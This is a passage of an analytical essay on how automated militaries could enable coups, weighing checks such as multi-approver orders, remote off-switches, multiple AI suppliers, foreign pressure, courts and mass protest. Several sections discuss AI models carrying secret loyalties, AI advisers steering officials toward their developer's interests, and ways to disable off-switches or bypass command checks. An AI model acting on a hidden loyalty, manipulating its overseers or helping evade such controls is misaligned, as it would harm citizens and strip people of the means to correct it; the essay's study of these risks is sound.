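One proposal would require several people to approve orders to large groups of machines, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. If the president chooses the approvers, he can replace them until he finds willing ones. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. Approvers chosen by parliament or the courts would be a stronger check, because the president could not lawfully dismiss them. He would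 have to ask engineers to bypass them, and the engineers would know they were helping him evade a check on his power.

Another proposal would keep the existing chain of command, with junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that generals could use large groups only through those officers. A president could get round this by promoting loyal officers, but in the earlier example he would need 30 of the 100 commanders, and replacing that many quickly would attract attention. It would be easier to have someone add a second channel, perhaps described as a wartime backup, through which headquarters could command the machines directly. The officers would keep their posts but could no longer block orders to the machines.

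Governments have gone furthest towards adopting the proposal to buy AI from several suppliers. The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies to bring in models from several vendors, in a memorandum on AI in national security called NSPM-11 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers because a secret loyalty in one company's products would then affect only part of the army. They add that the suppliers must not all build on AI from the same developer.

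Having several suppliers gives little protection against the president, however, and may make him stronger. He can drop one that objects, as happened to Anthropic, because the others remain. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, as CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports. Over time, this would leave the army with several suppliers that all accept the same terms.

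Davidson and colleagues want a hard-coded remote off-switch, under human control, that doesn't depend on an AI model behaving as intended. Such a switch would protect against misaligned machines and secret loyalties whoever held it, but it would work against a head of state only if somebody outside his control could use it. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 requires contracts to stop vendors from disabling important systems without federal approval. The government's reason is sound, since no army wants a company to be able to switch off its weapons in a war, and Torges would count such a company as a single point of failure. But the rule also removes one of the few holders of a switch who do not answer to the president.

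A court or parliament could hold the switch instead, but the president would want it disconnected. If disconnecting it took an hour's work on each machine, ten technicians could alter the 500 robots in a capital in just over a week. Any of the ten might reveal the plan, but if the switch could be disabled through software, an administrator could do it overnight with even less warning. An enemy would also try to steal the switch, so the court or parliament would need the same kind of split key as the commanders.

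The most restrictive proposal, which Davidson and colleagues call speculative, would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home. Only human soldiers could put down an insurrection, though the weapons could still fight foreign invaders and AI systems inside the country. A robot cannot easily tell a citizen from an invader, and a president could call protesters foreign agents, much as Yoon spoke of "anti-state forces". Police forces would resist the rule because it would also ban armed autonomous police robots. The rule's advantage is that breaches would be visible. Officers and passers-by cannot see a robot's instructions about the constitution, but they would all know that armed machines should not be facing a crowd in the capital.

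### Which limits commanders accept

Torges expects commanders to accept integrity of command and containment, which protect their control from intruders and faulty machines. Commanders often resist soundness of command because it restricts them, and it usually requires their agreement.

Nuclear history broadly supports him, although commanders have resisted even protective locks when they feared delay or felt insulted. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the air force kept the unlocking code for its missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The air force has denied this. In the 1960s the Royal Navy argued against coded locks, saying it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. British submarine crews can still launch without a code from outside.

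A president benefits from containment if it stops any general from controlling more than a tenth of the machines, and he may lose nothing if he still controls all of them himself. Rulers have long divided their subordinates' power in this way by setting up rival guards to prevent coups. A state could therefore adopt most of Torges's safeguards and be well protected against hackers and generals without placing any new limit on its head of state.

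Politicians who don't yet know who will command the machines have more reason to agree to limits. Suppose unchecked command means a gain of 10 for the party in office and a loss of 30 for the other party. A party with an even chance of holding office would lose 10 on average, so it should prefer a limit that binds both. Only a party that put its chance of holding office above 75 per cent would refuse. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that even powerful leaders would favour strong protection if they did not know where they would end up. They also think a leader is less likely to plan a coup if safeguards prevent a good opportunity from arising. Both points suggest acting early, since a president who already commands a large automated force knows that he or she would lose from a limit.

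### What military rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. People who authorise their use must act with care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the revision came out.

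The directive is defence department policy, not law, so the executive can rewrite it. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update it, with the new version to be reviewed every year. CSIS analysts want the update to cover the software that chooses targets as well as the drones that strike them. That would also matter for coups, because the software concentrates control over many machines.

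Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. Under the draft, human operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's text.

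These requirements would help an operator who wanted to stop an illegal attack, but they don't require a second person to approve a large order. A single loyal operator could meet all of them while using his machines to surround a parliament.

Other governments also focus on human control over individual weapons. Under NATO's principles for military AI, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. China's 2022 proposal to the United Nations would ban only weapons that combine several extreme features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they start.

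Alliances might divide command without intending to. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose rules apply when two NATO members run the same automated system but set different thresholds for a lethal attack. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before using shared systems. If the stricter threshold always applied, an ally's rules could block an attack that a country's own rules allowed, but only by machines that the two countries operated together.

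Pete Hegseth announced a Pentagon Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will combine the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. Its stated mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces, so its commander would not necessarily direct every drone in battle. The scattered programmes have slowed the Pentagon down, but they have also spread control of the machines among many people. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't legislate. Congress could pass a law limiting how many armed machines one officer may command, which would be easier before the new headquarters has any.

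## Rival states, companies and citizens as checks

Rules about who may command an army's machines help only while somebody can enforce them. If a president or a general evaded the rules and took the capital, those who could still stop him would include foreign governments, AI companies, the public, and the courts and legislature if he had left them in place.

### Other states

Foreign armies have removed some terrible rulers. In 1979 Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda, and Vietnamese troops drove Pol Pot from the Cambodian capital. An invader doesn't need the ruler's own soldiers to desert, so this check could still work after full automation. But it is rare. In Svolik's data, foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 dictators.

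Invasion is also least likely where the risk of an AI-enabled coup is probably highest. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and no foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. A new ruler would gain this protection as soon as other governments thought he might control the weapons, even if his hold on them was weak. Suppose a foreign government would gain 20 units by removing him but lose 1,000 if he launched one missile. It will stay out if it thinks the chance of a launch is above 2 per cent. If ten crews could each launch independently, and each had a 1 per cent chance of obeying him, the chance that at least one would obey is almost 10 per cent, which is enough to deter an invasion even though each crew would almost certainly refuse.

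Sanctions usually work by hurting people whose support a ruler needs, so they lose force as he needs fewer people. They would hurt an automated regime more if they cut off something the machines need, such as chips. Their record is poor even against ordinary governments. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 study of resistance campaigns around the world, found that sanctions had no effect on whether campaigns succeeded against governments that used violence. Campaigns that received open military or economic aid from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed. That may be partly because governments prefer to back movements that look likely to win.

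Other countries can also shelter a ruler's opponents. Ayatollah Khomeini led the last months of the Iranian revolution from a village near Paris, and his supporters in Iran shared cassettes of his speeches. He flew home on 1 February 1979, and ten days later the army declared itself neutral, which ended the old regime. An exile today could reach far more people, but Khomeini won because the soldiers stopped fighting, and machines that replaced soldiers might keep fighting.

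Automation would make sabotage more effective. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, although the plant had no internet connection. A foreign intelligence service could do much more damage to an army whose machines all ran the same software. The service would need AI about as good as the ruler's, and it would be attacking the forces of a state that might have nuclear weapons. It might also prefer to extract concessions from the ruler by threatening to disable his army, instead of freeing his subjects.

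Other countries can threaten a regime by attacking it or by outperforming it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar pointed out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries that ran things differently. A single power that dominated the world would face neither threat. She also thinks several such regimes might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources among them, though she is sceptical of claims that anything will last for ever.

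### A country that outgrew the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers how a country with a large lead in AI could escape foreign pressure without attacking anyone. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But Davidson thinks that once AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, because a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output. The biggest economy would then pull further ahead.

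Suppose the world has two economies, one producing 60 and the other 40, and each grows every year by a percentage equal to its size. In the first year, the larger one grows by 60 per cent to 96, and the smaller one by 40 per cent to 56. The larger economy's share of the total rises from 60 per cent to 63 per cent after one year, 77 per cent after three and 98 per cent after five. These growth rates are invented, but any rule under which bigger economies grow faster has a similar effect.

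Davidson's argument depends on several assumptions:

- Growth has to accelerate greatly, which he acknowledges most economists do not expect.
- The leading country needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.
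- The leader has to manage without foreign suppliers, at least for a while. No country can make advanced chips alone today.
- It has to stop other countries from copying its technology, which he considers the weakest part of the argument.

Copying is easier than inventing, because a foreign company can train its own AI on the answers of a model it pays to use, and can take a robot apart to copy it. American companies would also want to sell their products abroad, so their government would have to forbid profitable sales on a huge scale to prevent copying. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this, but thinks a small group that had staged a coup might. If obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block the exports and ignore the companies' complaints.

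He deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to prevent this. Those countries would have every reason to act early, just as a general would before machines replaced his division. A rival whose share of output fell from 40 per cent to 23 per cent in three years could still use sabotage or nuclear threats. Economic dominance would therefore fully protect a ruler only after several dangerous years. But a ruler might not need economic dominance, since North Korea has one of the world's smaller economies and nobody has invaded it since it acquired nuclear weapons.

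### AI companies

Competing AI companies can restrain one another. A rival's model can search a company's products for hidden loyalties, or find a flaw in its software before the company can exploit it. A government with several suppliers can drop one that threatens it. Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another on the most relevant measures for about two years.

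Cotra thinks this balance among AI companies could collapse once AI does AI research. Suppose every company advances one step a month and the leader is three months ahead. If the leader's AI then makes its research ten times as fast, it will take 30 steps in the three months before its nearest rival can do the same. The leader's AI might then be the only one good enough to defend the police and the army against itself. Using Anthropic's model as her example, Cotra imagines having "to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company's chief executive secretly controlled the AI, she writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

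In an appendix to his article on economic growth, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the whole world. He thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to use it to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and buildings before a competitor caught up. He puts the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its stock about once a month. Nobody could hide construction on that scale, and the host government could send in its army to stop it, unless the company's AI already controlled that army.

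Several companies do less to restrain a president, because he can replace any that refuses him. If he asked five companies for a robot army that obeyed only him, he would need just one to agree. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be about 17 per cent with five companies and 49 per cent with two. Hadshar adds that the executives of several leading companies could together hold far too much power even if none could defeat the others.

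Measures against a company coup can make it easier for a government to seize power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that audits for secret loyalties would make a company coup harder, but would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a way to disable its AI if the government used it to seize power. Government supervision of AI companies similarly gives more influence to officials who might abuse it. These examples don't show that audits are a bad idea, because a hidden off-switch planted by a well-meaning company would also be available to its next chief executive, who might misuse it.

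Companies also have commercial reasons not to act as checks. Amodei has warned about both undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies themselves. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises him for letting such countries invest in Anthropic. A company that refuses a foreign ruler's investment loses it to a competitor, much as a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms loses the contract to one.

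### Sharing strong AI more widely

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level with each other, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a close race would leave them less time to make their AI safe. She would rather the law required companies to sell the public any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking that they comply. Companies would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do something else.

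Requiring companies to sell access to their best AI models would remove exclusive access, so nobody could plan a coup with a better AI adviser than the government's own. But it would also let criminals and foreign spies buy the most dangerous hacking tools, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users. The Centre for Future Generations sees the same conflict in open models, which anyone can download. It considers them a protection against concentrated power, provided that society has strong defences against misuse.

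Equal access to a model does not mean equal power. If a company runs ten million copies and a newspaper can afford only a hundred, the newspaper is at a large disadvantage. Hadshar expects money to buy far more labour than it does now, because a rich organisation can add copies at once, whereas recruiting and training people takes years. She therefore wants computing power to be shared as well as models.

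Hadshar would especially like the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive is not alone in having it. Suppose a parliamentary committee receives 500,000 pages of contracts for military robots. At two minutes a page, 20 staff working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to read them. An AI could search them in an afternoon for a clause giving one official sole command. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, also hope that open and decentralised access to the best models would help citizens detect manipulation and organise against abuses by companies or governments.

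Giving courts and committees their own AI would be most useful before a coup, when exposure can still stop one. Once a coup has begun, a court with an excellent AI adviser can establish within minutes that the president's order is illegal, but somebody still has to stop him. A committee's AI would also have to come from a different developer than the army's, because two systems from the same developer could share a secret loyalty.

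### Why mass protest has worked

Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the data to 2019.

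| Campaigns | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The figures probably overstate how often nonviolent campaigns succeed, because a movement that the police crush in its first week is seldom recorded. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this and asked experts to suggest failed campaigns they had missed. The advantage of nonviolent campaigns over violent ones is large enough that missing cases probably do not explain all of it.

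They gave two main reasons for it. First, more people will join a peaceful campaign than an armed one, and violence against unarmed people can turn the public and the ruler's own supporters against him. Second, soldiers have less to fear from protesters than from rebels who might kill them, so they should be more willing to change sides. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, those in which large numbers of soldiers or police stopped obeying orders were more than four times as likely to succeed.

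Defection by enforcers was important but not essential to success. It occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, so almost half of the nonviolent successes happened without it. When Stephan and Chenoweth tested whether nonviolent methods made defection more likely, they found no statistically significant effect. They suggested that their measure was too strict because it left out civil servants and other civilians who withdrew their support, as happened in several of the 1989 revolutions. The size of a campaign may matter more. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a set of notes on the book that grew out of the study, Levine reports that 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns won over members of the security forces.

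Peaceful campaigns became more common in the 2010s but succeeded less often. Chenoweth counts 96 that began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade. She considers explanations such as governments learning to infiltrate movements and provoke violence, or getting diplomatic support from powerful allies, but puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. At their peak, campaigns drew an average of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Later campaigns relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes. Organising online brought out crowds quickly, but it left weak organisations behind and made members easier to watch. More than half of the later campaigns had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

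Hardly any of the governments in these campaigns had automated forces, so automation did not cause the decline. The decline does mean that citizens may already be a weaker check by the time automation begins.

### If there is nobody left to defect

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that dictatorships using AI would no longer be limited by what human enforcers are willing to do. The protest data allow a rough estimate of how much this would reduce their opponents' chances. If every successful nonviolent campaign that relied on defecting soldiers or police had failed, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns for 1900–2006 would have fallen from 53 per cent to about 25 per cent, roughly the rate for violent campaigns. The 25 per cent figure may be too low, because some of those campaigns would have won without defections. It may also be too high, because many of the other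 successful campaigns probably won through strikes or rulers' fear that soldiers would refuse orders, and AI could weaken those pressures too.

A strike hurts a ruler only if he needs the work. If machines produced nine-tenths of a country's output, a strike by every remaining worker would directly stop only a tenth of it. The workers would have more power if they did work the machines relied on, such as repairing power lines. Hadshar thinks manual workers may become more valuable for some years, because AI will probably learn office work before robots can do physical work, and she hopes people will use that time to strengthen their institutions. But a ruler who needed only a few thousand electricians and dockers could pay them well, so they would have little reason to strike on behalf of everyone else.

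Some effects of protest would remain. Crowds can block roads, show a ruler's remaining partners that he has lost control, and persuade foreign governments to act. A ruler may also hesitate to order a massacre, as Yoon seems to have hesitated. Surveillance does not remove people's reasons for protesting, which in China include unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. Carrozza and colleagues point out that deleting a post can alert people that something has happened. But the officials who deal with those protests today are human, and some can be embarrassed, persuaded or frightened.

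A government's opponents will have new technology too. In her interview with Truex, Molly Roberts expects a "cat and mouse game" between the two sides. She was mainly discussing information, though, and better information would not stop armed robots.

Cheap drones might help citizens resist a ruler who controls advanced AI. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies in Myanmar bombed military posts with modified commercial drones and captured more than a hundred posts within weeks. The army then bought more drones and jamming equipment and later retook some of the lost towns. Drones let a small group destroy expensive equipment, but a ruler who controls factories and ports can replace his losses more easily than rebels can. Opponents in a closely watched capital would also lack the Myanmar rebels' territory, years of military experience and border with China.

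Automation could change how peaceful and armed resistance compare. Violence has usually hurt opposition movements, partly because soldiers under attack stick together. Robots would not react this way, but unarmed protesters could not win their sympathy either. Attacks on the machines might still frighten the public and the ruler's officials, and would endanger people nearby. Nobody has fought such a campaign, and the data on resistance to human armies give little guidance.

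### Courts, legislatures and elections

A small group might gain control without any of this fighting. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that courts, elections and social norms "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds", and that people with vast AI workforces might bypass them.

She imagines an American future in which elections continue but have very little effect. Parties use AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everybody else believes.

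A scenario in Hadshar's profile for the same organisation shows how a legal check could fail. In it, the United States puts its AI development under an Oversight Council in 2029, and a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would strengthen Apex, economic forecasts from the council's AI predict disaster and China taking the lead. People ask their own AI assistants, which run on models from the merging companies and give answers that also support the merger. The president drops the proposal, and nobody has broken a law that a court could enforce.

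Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most people who are powerful now. Rich people and rival companies would have a lot to lose and the means to resist. Hadshar replied that change might be too fast for institutions to respond, or too confusing for people to see what was happening. Secret deals between companies and officials might look like ordinary corruption until it was too late. War, unemployment or a dispute about rights for AI might distract everyone, and the winners would have enough money to buy off many of the losers. She added that countries and companies already race for dominance in AI, although most of them would be worse off if somebody else won.

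Another objection is that the world may not change so fast. Hadshar agrees that a company could build a secret robot army only if AI improved itself extremely quickly. But she thinks a head of state could install personally loyal AI in the government at a much slower pace, and that voters would also lose influence gradually. She would expect institutions to cope if change stayed at its present speed, so her argument depends on much faster change, though not on AI improving itself extremely quickly.

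Recent events suggest that speed matters less than whether people recognise the danger. South Korea's lawmakers voted to end martial law 159 minutes after Yoon declared it, because soldiers were breaking into their building and the threat was obvious. In the United States, Judge Lin took 27 days to block the ban on Anthropic, which looked to many officials like a contract dispute. Hadshar's scenario is most convincing where each step looks like ordinary politics. A coup that placed robots outside parliament would be much harder to overlook, but members might have only minutes to meet before the doors closed.

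Courts also need people to carry out their rulings. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If he told them to ignore a judge, each marshal would have to decide whether to obey, and some might resign or testify. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton". If the marshals were machines, a president could block enforcement of a court order by changing their instructions.
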